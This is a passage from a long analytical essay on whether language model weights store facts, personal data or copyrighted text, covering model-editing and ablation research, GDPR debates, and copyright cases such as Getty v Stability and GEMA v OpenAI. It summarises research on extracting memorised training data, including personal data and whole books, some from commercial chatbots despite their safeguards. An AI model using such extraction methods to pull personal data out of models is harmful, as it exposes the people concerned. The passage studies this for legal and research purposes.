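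Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing a fact to a layer of GPT-J barely helps to predict how well editing that layer will work. Tracing should be a better predictor if editing works because the fact is in the edited layer. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, with edits at nine layers. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

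ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

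Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit is little evidence of which layer held the fact before. It is also poor evidence that the old fact is gone, so anyone who relies on editing to remove information from a model needs a separate test of whether it was removed.

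Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits were narrower than a change of fact should be. They edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada. It then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The model had treated the two terms alike before the edit, so ROME may have changed only one of several routes to the same answer. This seems at least as likely as Niu and colleagues' suspicion that the original facts are just as tied to particular wordings.

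### What removing a part shows

Removing a part tests whether it is necessary, but the result can mislead in both directions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. When they did this to layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer, which made up for part of the loss. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. The model had these backups even though its developers had not used dropout, which switches off units at random during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

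Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared what a head adds directly to the score of the correct next token with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, changes later in the network have repaired the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers show some repair, but the amount varies greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes improves the prediction. Multiplying by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for repair.

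Repair doesn't have to come from a second component with the same information. Before the final scoring, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream a little shorter, so the remaining contributions count for more. If the factor changes from $S$ to $S'$, and $d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the score changes by

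$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\times \text{old score} + \frac{S}{S'}\times d$$

If the old score is 15, $S/S'$ is 1.02 and $d$ is −0.5, the score falls by 0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale could account for all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, but erase less once the head is removed.

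So a component whose ablation has little effect may still have been contributing to the answer, like one of the duplicate units in the XOR network. The opposite mistake is to infer from a large effect that the component held the answer. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells an example from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, in which a researcher removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and finds that they buzz. The transistor is evidently necessary for normal sound, but this doesn't explain how a radio works, and nobody would conclude that the transistor contained the music.

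Removing a part can destroy one ability and spare the rest even if the part isn't specific to that ability. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of evidence on a system that engineers already understand at every level. They simulated a classic microprocessor running three video games, removed its transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Many removals made no difference, and many others stopped all three games. But some stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, and a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that those transistors were specific to that game.

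The processor has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The ones that seemed to be belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding numbers, which any program can use. Donkey Kong differs from the other games in its program, which isn't stored in the processor's transistors. Poor data doesn't explain the error, because in a simulation the experimenter can remove any transistor and repeat the test without noise.

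A neuron whose removal affects only the question about Michael Jordan's sport could likewise be doing some general job that happens to matter for that prompt. Knowing what the microprocessor's circuits compute rules out the wrong conclusion there, but nobody yet knows this about the feed-forward layers that look up an athlete's sport.

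## The token argument in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People can ask whoever controls such data for a copy, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. If the weights of a language model contain personal data, these rights apply to the weights, and a company needs a legal basis even to store them. If they don't, the law covers only the training data and the finished system's inputs and outputs.

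The Hamburg Commissioner took the second view in July 2024. The Court of Justice of the EU had not yet ruled on language models, so the Commissioner combined a technical description of them with the court's decisions on other kinds of data. The argument has six steps:

1. Text enters a model only as tokens, which are usually smaller than words.
2. Single tokens such as "Mü" and "ller" "lack individual information content" and are not placeholders for anything that has it.
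3. The embeddings, which are the model's learned "knowledge", record only relations between tokens and are "merely mathematical representations of the trained input".
4. Information is personal data only if it has a "direct, targeted association" with a person.
5. So the model stores no personal data.
6. So nobody can demand access, correction or erasure in the model itself, and unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model later.

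The Commissioner accepts that the GDPR applies to training and that people have rights over a chatbot's input and output. The dispute is about the model itself. The argument moves from the model's parts in steps 2 and 3 to the whole model in step 5, so it also needs the premise that if no token or embedding relates to a person, nothing in the model does.

### Letters, digits and tokens

The first two steps are broadly true but matter less than they seem. Even if "Müller" were a single token, that token would carry no information about any particular Müller.

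A text can contain information about a person even if none of its characters does. A German biography of Konrad Adenauer consists of about 30 different letters, plus digits and punctuation marks, and none of these carries any information about him. The Commissioner gives a similar example. A library card that shows only a series of digits can be personal data because the library can look up whose it is, even though no single digit on the card relates to anyone.

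A defender of the argument could answer that a book and a library card fix the order of their characters, while a vocabulary of tokens doesn't. In the same way, a printer's box of metal type contains no biography, although it could be used to print one. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the third step, that is, on whether training also stores something about how the tokens go together in statements about people.

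### Relations between tokens

The Commissioner's example of a stored relation is that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). That is indeed a pattern in the language and not a fact about Mia Müller.

The third step would be true of a model that stored only relations between neighbouring tokens. Such a model would give " gel" the same probability after "Mia Müller hat" as after "Anna Schmidt hat", because the last token is " hat" in both cases. It might produce "Mia Müller hat gelogen" by chance, but it couldn't have learnt that Mia Müller in particular had lied. A transformer can learn this because its predictions also depend on the name.

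VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), a Swiss law firm's reply to the Hamburg paper and similar views, uses Donald Trump's date of birth as a counterexample. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, reliably gave it as 14 June 1946, even when the lawyers varied the wording of the question and the randomness of the sampling. If a model gives the right day and month a probability of 0.9, the name has raised that probability more than 300-fold, because without information about the person the model could hardly do better than 1 in 365. No pattern in the English language links the name to that day, so the model must have learnt the link from texts about Trump and can only have stored it in its weights.

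Mia Müller is a convenient example for the Commissioner's side because the name is common and a model may well have learnt nothing about anyone who has it. An argument that no model stores personal data must also hold for famous people such as Trump.

Embeddings are also the wrong place to look for most of this knowledge, since much of the recall of facts about people happens in later layers. VISCHER similarly objects that the Commissioner considers only one of the many levels at which a model stores information. If "embeddings" is read more generously, as a loose name for everything the model has learnt, the third step becomes the claim that none of the weights, even taken together, hold information about a person, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

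The Commissioner adds that a model's parameters "cannot be specifically adjusted without risking the model's overall functionality", and cites Anthropic's experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. That experiment disrupted the model because researchers set the feature to an extreme value. They were able to find and change a concept as specific as one bridge, which is evidence against the Commissioner's claim that training keeps only "general patterns and correlations".

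Changing one fact in a model cleanly is still difficult. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-J so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, but when asked about the president in other words, it still answered "Trump". The Commissioner is therefore partly right about adjustment, but the difficulty of removing a fact from a model doesn't show that the model never contained it.

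### Statistics about people and statistics about texts

The Danish data protection authority had concluded in October 2023 that AI models contain no personal data, but for a different reason. According to the Hamburg Commissioner, the Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is produced by processing personal data but isn't personal data itself if it contains only aggregated figures and conclusions.

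This argument is better than the one about tokens because it compares one whole with another, and it is right about many models. For example, a formula that estimates house prices from floor area and location, with a few dozen weights fitted to a million sales, reveals practically nothing about any one seller.

Aggregation doesn't always protect people, though. If 20 employees earn 50,000 euros on average, then one leaves and the other 19 earn 49,000 on average, anyone can work out that the one who left earned 69,000 (1,000,000 minus 931,000). Whether a statistical report is anonymous depends on what people can work out from its figures, and the same should apply to a model.

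The comparison also leaves out that a language model can combine many texts about one person, whereas an average salary combines facts about many people. If a thousand articles give the same date of birth for one politician, the result of training on them is still a fact about that person. VISCHER notes that information about a person can survive in a model if it is frequent enough in the training data, so public figures and people who publish a lot are the most affected. The Danish comparison may be quite accurate for somebody who appears once in a large collection of text.

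Nolte and colleagues object that one can query a language model with a person's name, which one can't do with a statistical report. This alone doesn't prove much, since a model could invent an answer about a person it has no information on. The difference matters when the answer contains information that couldn't be inferred from the name alone.

### Chance matches, encryption and effort

Several of the Commissioner's other points don't reason from parts to wholes, so they don't fall with the token argument.

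One is that a model can produce a true statement about someone by chance. VISCHER shows how to look into this. The lawyers asked GPT-4o in German for the birthday of the privacy activist Max Schrems at three settings of randomness, and got 9, 14 and 3 October 1987. A slightly different question produced 11 October. The model seemed to have the month and year but to be guessing the day, and a guess among the 31 days of October is right about 3 per cent of the time. When they asked about "Maximilian Schrems", however, it gave 11 October with a relatively high probability, so it may have linked that day to the longer form of the name. (The lawyers left open what the true date is.)

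Stable answers are evidence that the model contains some information, but not that the information is true. Both VISCHER and Nolte et al. point out that false information can still be personal data. For example, someone might want their date of birth corrected if a model consistently gets it wrong.

The Commissioner also responds to the comparison of a model to an encrypted file, saying that the right key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas no key restores all the training data from a model. This is correct and a fair reply to the comparison, but it doesn't show that a model keeps nothing about anyone. A heavily compressed photograph has lost most of its original data and may still show a recognisable face. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word. The range is so wide that it is only a rough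 guide, but even the lowest estimate would mean a billion memorised words for a model trained on a trillion.

The most serious of these points concerns effort. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a person is identifiable only if the means of identification are lawful and don't take disproportionate time, money and labour. The Commissioner argues that extracting training data from a model takes expertise that ordinary users lack, may break German law, and proves nothing unless one can compare the output with the original training data. (The Commissioner treats this as a secondary argument, because on the main one a model holds nothing that relates to a person, so the means of identifying somebody don't matter.)

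Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports that researchers from universities and Google DeepMind extracted 10,000 examples of identifiable data from ChatGPT on a budget of 200 dollars. The Commissioner replies that the money covered only the queries, not the researchers' skill and time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. This seems a fair objection if the aim is to prove that a passage came from the training data. But someone who gets a correct date of birth from a chatbot has that information whether or not anyone proves where it came from, and can check it elsewhere.

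Extracting training data about well-known people does not require an attack. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a 2025 submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the law professor Pesch notes that simple questions beginning "Who is…" can be enough to get training data out of a chatbot. Pesch adds that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pretrained language models, and that nobody can yet tell how much more they will extract. The argument from effort may therefore hold for a person who appears in a few obscure documents, at least until extraction methods improve, but not for a model as a whole.

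### The European Data Protection Board's test

No experiment can settle what the law means by information "relating to" a person. The Commissioner surveys cases about internet addresses, examination answers, vehicle identification numbers and similar data, and concludes that the information in each case was meant to point to a particular person or that person's property. If the law requires such a direct link, a model that reliably gives somebody's date of birth might still store no personal data.

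Nolte and colleagues read the same case law more broadly. The Court of Justice held in the case about examination answers that personal data potentially covers all kinds of information, objective or subjective. They also argue that the format is irrelevant, since a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data even though nobody can recognise a face or a voice in the stored numbers.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body responsible for the consistent application of the GDPR, also took the broader view. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the Board answered no in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) starts from nearly the same technical description as the Hamburg paper, that models usually contain no separate records, only parameters representing probabilistic relationships. It nevertheless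 concludes that parameters can "absorb" personal data and "may still retain the original information of those data". Information can relate to a person even if software is needed to reveal the connection.

The Board asks authorities to decide case by case whether such a model contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant "for any data subject", given all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The authorities should consider the training data, who has access to the model, what identification would cost and how the technology is developing. They may demand more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. Successful tests count only as evidence that the model resists the attacks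 the developer tried.

Nolte and colleagues take the Board to imply that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The opinion is more cautious, although the burden it puts on developers may often lead to the same result.

Under this test, one part of what a model has learnt can justify a conclusion about the whole model. If somebody can easily extract one fact about one identifiable person, the model isn't anonymous, just as a toy contains lead if one of its parts does. It is harder to conclude that a model is anonymous because the risk to each person is low. Suppose the training data covers 100 million people and each has a one-in-a-million chance that their data will come out. The risk to each person looks insignificant, but the expected number of people exposed is 100. "For any data subject" most naturally refers to each person separately, which leaves it unclear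 how much the total should count.

### An answer that depends on the user

Moerel and Storm (2024) call the title question of *Do LLMs 'store' personal data?* "the wrong question". The law firm VISCHER also thinks the usual question is poorly framed, because data protection law imposes duties on people and organisations, not on objects such as models. On the firm's reading of the case law, whether information is personal data depends on who has it and what means of identification they are reasonably likely to use.

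With a language model, one of those means is the prompt. VISCHER compares the model to a safe full of personal data and the prompt to its key. If nobody with access to the safe has the key, they don't have personal data in the legal sense. To find out whether a model contains personal data about somebody, one would ask:

- who writes the prompts, and who sees the output;
- whether these people are reasonably likely to write prompts that bring out information about identifiable people which wasn't already in the prompt;
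- whether the answers stay the same when the wording and the randomness change.

Suppose one company uses a model only to translate technical manuals, and another offers the same model to the public as a chatbot. On this view, the first company's copy contains no personal data because that company has little reason to ask about anyone's private life, while the second company's copy does because it has to expect questions about public figures. VISCHER concludes that the models contain no personal data in many and perhaps most applications.

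Two identical files can differ in what they "contain" because the word here is short for a legal judgement about the file as held by a particular party. VISCHER agrees that the weights hold Trump's date of birth at both companies. So a company can reach the Commissioner's practical conclusion for a particular use without relying on the premise about tokens.

A weakness of this approach is that a model's uses can change. A company might start asking its translation model about job applicants, or somebody might copy the file. The EDPB wants authorities to consider unintended reuse and disclosure of the model, and access by third parties. VISCHER also counts people's interest in writing a prompt, as well as their ability to write it, so the answer depends on predictions about behaviour.

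California addressed the question by statute in 2024, when Assembly Bill 1008 amended its privacy law to include AI systems that can output personal information among the formats in which such information can exist. Bloomberg Tax described the proposal as a more absolutist approach. A legislature can define its terms without settling how a network stores facts.

### Hamburg's position since 2024

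The Hamburg Commissioner may no longer hold the view in the discussion paper. Pesch reports in a footnote, citing two unnamed independent sources, that the Commissioner expressly gave it up at a hearing before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 22 May 2025. A consumer association had asked the court to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused the request on 23 May.

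The Cologne judges accepted part of each side's description. They said that AI systems are not the same as data archives and usually consist only of parameters for calculating probabilities. They also recognised a legally relevant risk that a model will "remember" personal data and reproduce it. The ruling was preliminary and concerned whether the training was lawful, so it didn't decide whether the finished model is personal data.

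Later work by the authority (HmbBfDI) fits what Pesch reports but doesn't confirm it. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, uses the EDPB's opinion as the standard for LLMoin, a language model system for Hamburg's public administration. The authority checked whether filters and standing instructions adequately limited the risk of extracting personal data "from the language model", and found them sufficient for a limited group of internal users. The quoted wording suggests the model may contain personal data. But the authority's 2024 paper had also told operators to guard against extraction, while doubting that anything extracted would count as personal data.

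In practice the authority still concentrates on the system around the model. In LLMoin, requests for correction or erasure are handled with a list of blocked content and by routing certain queries differently, without changing the weights. A person can therefore get some protection without anyone finding and removing a fact from the network. However, anyone who runs the weights without the filters may still get the information.

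Other German authorities and lawyers now largely assume that models memorise data. IAPP's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models* reports that the federal commissioner's 2025 consultation asked for ways of "dealing with memorized data". Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* discusses what a copyright judgment that treats language models as storing data could mean for data protection.

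The International Center for Law & Economics' *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) still uses the older wording, describing parameters as encoding probability distributions over sequences of tokens, "not discrete entries" like those in a database. This is accurate, and the EDPB says much the same. But a distribution over whole sequences can make a person's date of birth far more probable than any other date after their name, in which case it holds that date without having an entry for it.

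HmbBfDI reports a similar argument about software that the Hamburg police use to detect suspicious movements on video. The institute that develops it says the models store only abstract parameters and the Hamburg footage is a very small part of the training data, which makes it practically impossible to reconstruct particular recordings. The authority had no serious objections to the training. The conclusion is more plausible here than for a chatbot, since the software flags scenes for police officers and doesn't answer questions about people. The abstractness of the parameters can't explain this difference, because a language model's parameters are just as abstract.

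## Whether numerical weights can be a copy of a work

Copyright disputes raise a similar question about novels, songs and photographs, but copyright protects the way a work is expressed, not the facts in it. A model that reliably gives Donald Trump's date of birth holds that fact, though it may not hold a single sentence from any biography of him. To contain a copy of a biography, it would have to hold much of the wording.

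*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) argues that both sides in the American lawsuits oversimplify. Technology companies say a model holds only "statistical correlations" and so copies no particular work. Writers say it is a giant copying machine that stores their books and recombines them.

AI companies argue that because weights are numbers, a model can't contain a copy of a work. Authors can often point to passages that somebody has extracted from a model, and they infer from those passages that the model contains everything in its training data.

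### A passage as a list of probabilities

An e-book file is a list of numbers, and it contains a book. So the fact that a model's weights are only numbers doesn't show that the model contains no book.

The version about correlations is better because it describes the weights' effect, which is to make some tokens more likely than others after a given text. Although these likelihoods are not sentences, by the chain rule they determine a passage if every token in it has a probability close to 1 given the text before it.

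Researchers usually test this with passages of 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words. They give the model the 50 tokens that come before the passage in the book and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries to get the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 |
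| 0.871 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.48 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10¹⁶ |

Lowering the per-token probability from 0.99 to 0.90 makes the passage more than 100 times less likely. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001, the value in the fourth row.

The last row is for a book the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on novels published in 2025, after the training data ended. For one of these, they computed the probabilities of about 62,000 passages. Excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, or an average of 0.48 per token. That is a good average for an unfamiliar novel, but the passage's probability is still 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

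A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, including books that nobody has written. So a model doesn't contain a passage just because it could produce it. The useful evidence is that the model gives the passage a far higher probability than general skill with the language would explain.

The probability that a model reproduces a whole book depends heavily on how one runs it. Suppose a book has 100,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99 when the preceding text is correct. A program that samples tokens at random would reproduce the whole book with probability 0.99 to the power of 100,000, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶. A program that always picks the most likely token would reproduce it every time. Both programs use the same weights, so a tiny probability of reproducing the book by sampling is no evidence that the weights don't contain the book.

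### Some books and not others

If training encoded all works about equally well, extracting passages from one book would imply that the rest of the training data is in the model too. Cooper and colleagues tested this condition on 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, testing a new passage at every step, and calculated how much of the book lay inside at least one extractable passage.

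The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Meta's Llama models and the research model Pythia 12B were trained on it, so whether a model was trained on a book doesn't explain the differences below. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Share extractable at a probability of at least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
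| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books give results like those for *Sandman Slim* in most of the models, so the premise that training affects all works alike is far from true. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B provides almost no evidence about whether the model also contains Kadrey's novel.

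A model is too small to be a copy of everything it was trained on. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 terabytes of text at four characters per token. But this difference in size doesn't show that the model contains no particular work, though people use it to argue that. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so as plain text it would take up about one 500,000th of the model's file.

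The reverse mistake is to infer from the average for a whole collection how much of a single book a model holds. Only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model holds effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Defendants cite low rates like 0.6 per cent to call memorisation a rare "bug". If the books were equally long, 0.6 per cent of 200,000 books would be as much text as 1,200 entire books. The average doesn't show whether the model holds a few sentences from each book or all of some books and none of others.

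Being able to extract passages doesn't show that a whole book can be extracted, because the test supplies the correct preceding text each time. Recovering a book this way would require already having half of it. So Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just six tokens from the first line of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. The result was a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They had to help a little by inserting the next chapter heading wherever the model would have stopped, and they describe this book as an extreme case.

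A low score can also result from testing with a short prompt. About 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50 tokens of preceding text, and nearly 80 per cent with 800 tokens. Other books stayed mostly unextractable however long the prompt, so longer prompts don't make everything count as memorised.

An extracted passage does not prove that a model was trained on the book it appears in. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it reproduced four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were famous quotations that appear in the book, including lines from the King James Bible, and the model had presumably memorised them from other sources.

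### Copies with small changes

A passage with one comma changed fails an exact-match test, though the change would not matter to a court. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the continuations it can find that differ from the original by only a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gives the exact wording a probability of 0.14. Adding two slightly different versions brings the total to 0.36.

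The researchers can't check every variant, because changing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion possibilities. Sampling would take around 100,000 attempts per passage to estimate a probability near 0.001 reliably. They instead keep the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The sum leaves out any variants the search misses, so it can underestimate the true total but not overestimate it. On Wikipedia text, counting close variants raised the share of extractable passages in the open model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. Some passages had zero probability of being reproduced exactly but a total above 0.85 when close variants were included.

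Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders don't see the probabilities and the companies add safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract 13 books from four commercial models of 2025. Only near-exact passages of at least 100 words counted. The best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. For the books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

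Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the settings differed from model to model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. This suggests that its safeguards worked at that point, but doesn't indicate whether the remaining chapters are in the weights.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, are not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. According to the law firm CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty acknowledged that the weights neither store nor comprise a reproduction of any particular work, and argued that this didn't matter. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether weights can store pictures, and its ruling is not a finding that they can't.

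Getty relied on section 27 of the UK's copyright act, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Training had involved copying Getty's photographs, so Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, calls this a "but for" argument, since the weights would not have existed without the copied photographs.

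The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected it. In a passage quoted in Sookman (2025), *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, she says it isn't enough that somebody made copies at the same time as the model. This seems right in general. A critic might need a pirated copy of a novel to write a review, but the review is not a copy of the novel.

Smith did not accept that weights fall outside the law because they are intangible. According to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court thought that denying protection merely because a storage medium is intangible would be inconsistent with the act. Getty lost instead because an infringing copy has to be a copy, and both sides agreed that these weights weren't one.

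Other parts of the case suggest that the agreed premise needed more care. The judgment, published by The National Archives, records that the experts on both sides agreed that models trained on pornographic and violent images can produce such content because it is "effectively encoded in the model weights". This is consistent with the main finding, since a model can encode what a kind of picture looks like without encoding any one picture. Watermarks are a more difficult example. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* notes that early versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on watermarked images, often generated watermarks. Because a watermark is a particular design repeated across a great many photographs, the weights could have held it without holding any of the photographs underneath.

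Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Her short High Court judgment on this, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), describes the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model as an important question that no court had considered before. She also wanted it on record that Getty had abandoned its claims about training, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on them.

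Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). It still argues that an infringing copy needn't be an actual copy, according to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (2025). Even if Getty wins on that ground, the decision won't show that the weights store any photographs.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*

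A week after the *Getty* ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided a case in which the claimant did argue that a model contained its works. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, showed that ChatGPT reproduced well-known song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright through both the outputs and the model itself. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the ruling was under appeal.

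The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output, without inspecting the weights, and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. It reasoned that the model must have memorised them, so they were fixed in its parameters, and that it made no difference how they were distributed there or that they took the form of probabilities. The relevant EU directive defines reproduction broadly enough to support this, since it covers copying "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part".

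This argument goes from what the whole model does to what its weights must hold, so it doesn't depend on what any single weight contains. It needs the premise that the text couldn't have come from anywhere else. In a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote, Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann wrote that memorised content must be in the parameters because "There is nowhere else it could be." That is hard to dispute when the model has no access to the web and the prompt doesn't contain the lyrics.

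The London and Munich decisions had opposite outcomes, and *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) presents them as opposites. But their reasoning conflicts less than one would expect. The London judge started from an agreement that the model stored no works, while the Munich court had evidence that a model had stored some. A court could consistently accept both decisions by holding that a model is a copy of the works it has memorised but not of other works.

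According to Okoń, the copyright scholars Leistner and Antoine object that no work can be identified within the parameters. If they mean that nobody can point to the weights that hold a given lyric, they are probably right, since the same weights help to store many things at once. But the Munich court's argument doesn't depend on locating the lyric in particular weights. We can know that a compressed file contains a song by playing it, even if no stretch of the file corresponds to the second verse. The objection would show that the parameters contain no copy only if the law required a copy to be identifiable without running the program that reads it.

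In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls used in player pianos weren't copies of the music, because people couldn't read them as music. Today's US copyright act instead counts an object as a copy if people can perceive the work in it "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Cooper and colleagues cite the argument that memorised text in weights satisfies this definition. I expect a court would accept this argument fairly easily for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, but much less easily for a passage that a model reproduces once in a thousand attempts.

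### *GEMA v Suno*

GEMA made a similar argument about music in its case against Suno, which makes a song-generating model. Conventus Law reports that GEMA relied on outputs to prove that six works were fixed in the model. The prompts contained the lyrics, a title and a style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Matching lyrics in the output therefore don't prove anything about the weights, because the words were in the prompt, but the prompt can't explain a matching melody.

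GEMA had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and more attempts make a coincidental match more likely. If a song in the right style, set to the right words, had a 1 per cent chance of resembling the original melody closely enough by coincidence, 4 attempts would produce at least one match about 4 per cent of the time, and 176 attempts about 83 per cent of the time. The true chance may be far lower than 1 per cent, especially for a long and distinctive melody. But anyone who presents the best of 176 outputs has to show that the chance is that low, and to include the number of attempts in the evidence.

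Conventus Law also explains that Suno's system rounds the recordings to a limited set of values before training, which discards fine detail, so the finished model doesn't contain the recordings. This argument is reasonable for recordings but poor for compositions, because a melody can survive the loss of nearly everything that distinguishes one recording of it from another.

### *Like Company v Google*

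When a chatbot can look things up, output that matches a work is also weak evidence that the weights contain it. In *Like Company v Google*, a press publisher complains about the use of its news articles by Google's Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the EU for guidance. According to the law firm William Fry, Google argues that Gemini doesn't store or retrieve copies of articles. These are separate claims, because a system that fetches an article from the web and puts it in the prompt can repeat the article even if the weights hold none of it.

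In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, dated 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) treats the training of a chatbot separately from its use of articles to answer questions. (An Advocate General advises the court, which needn't follow the advice.) He presumes that the chatbot used the publisher's articles to answer questions, and concentrates on that use. He considers the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles.

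He discusses the training questions anyway, and considers "the trained model in itself" under the heading that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. He says some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the court follows his advice on admissibility, it can decide the case without ruling on whether weights can be a copy.

### How easily the work must come out

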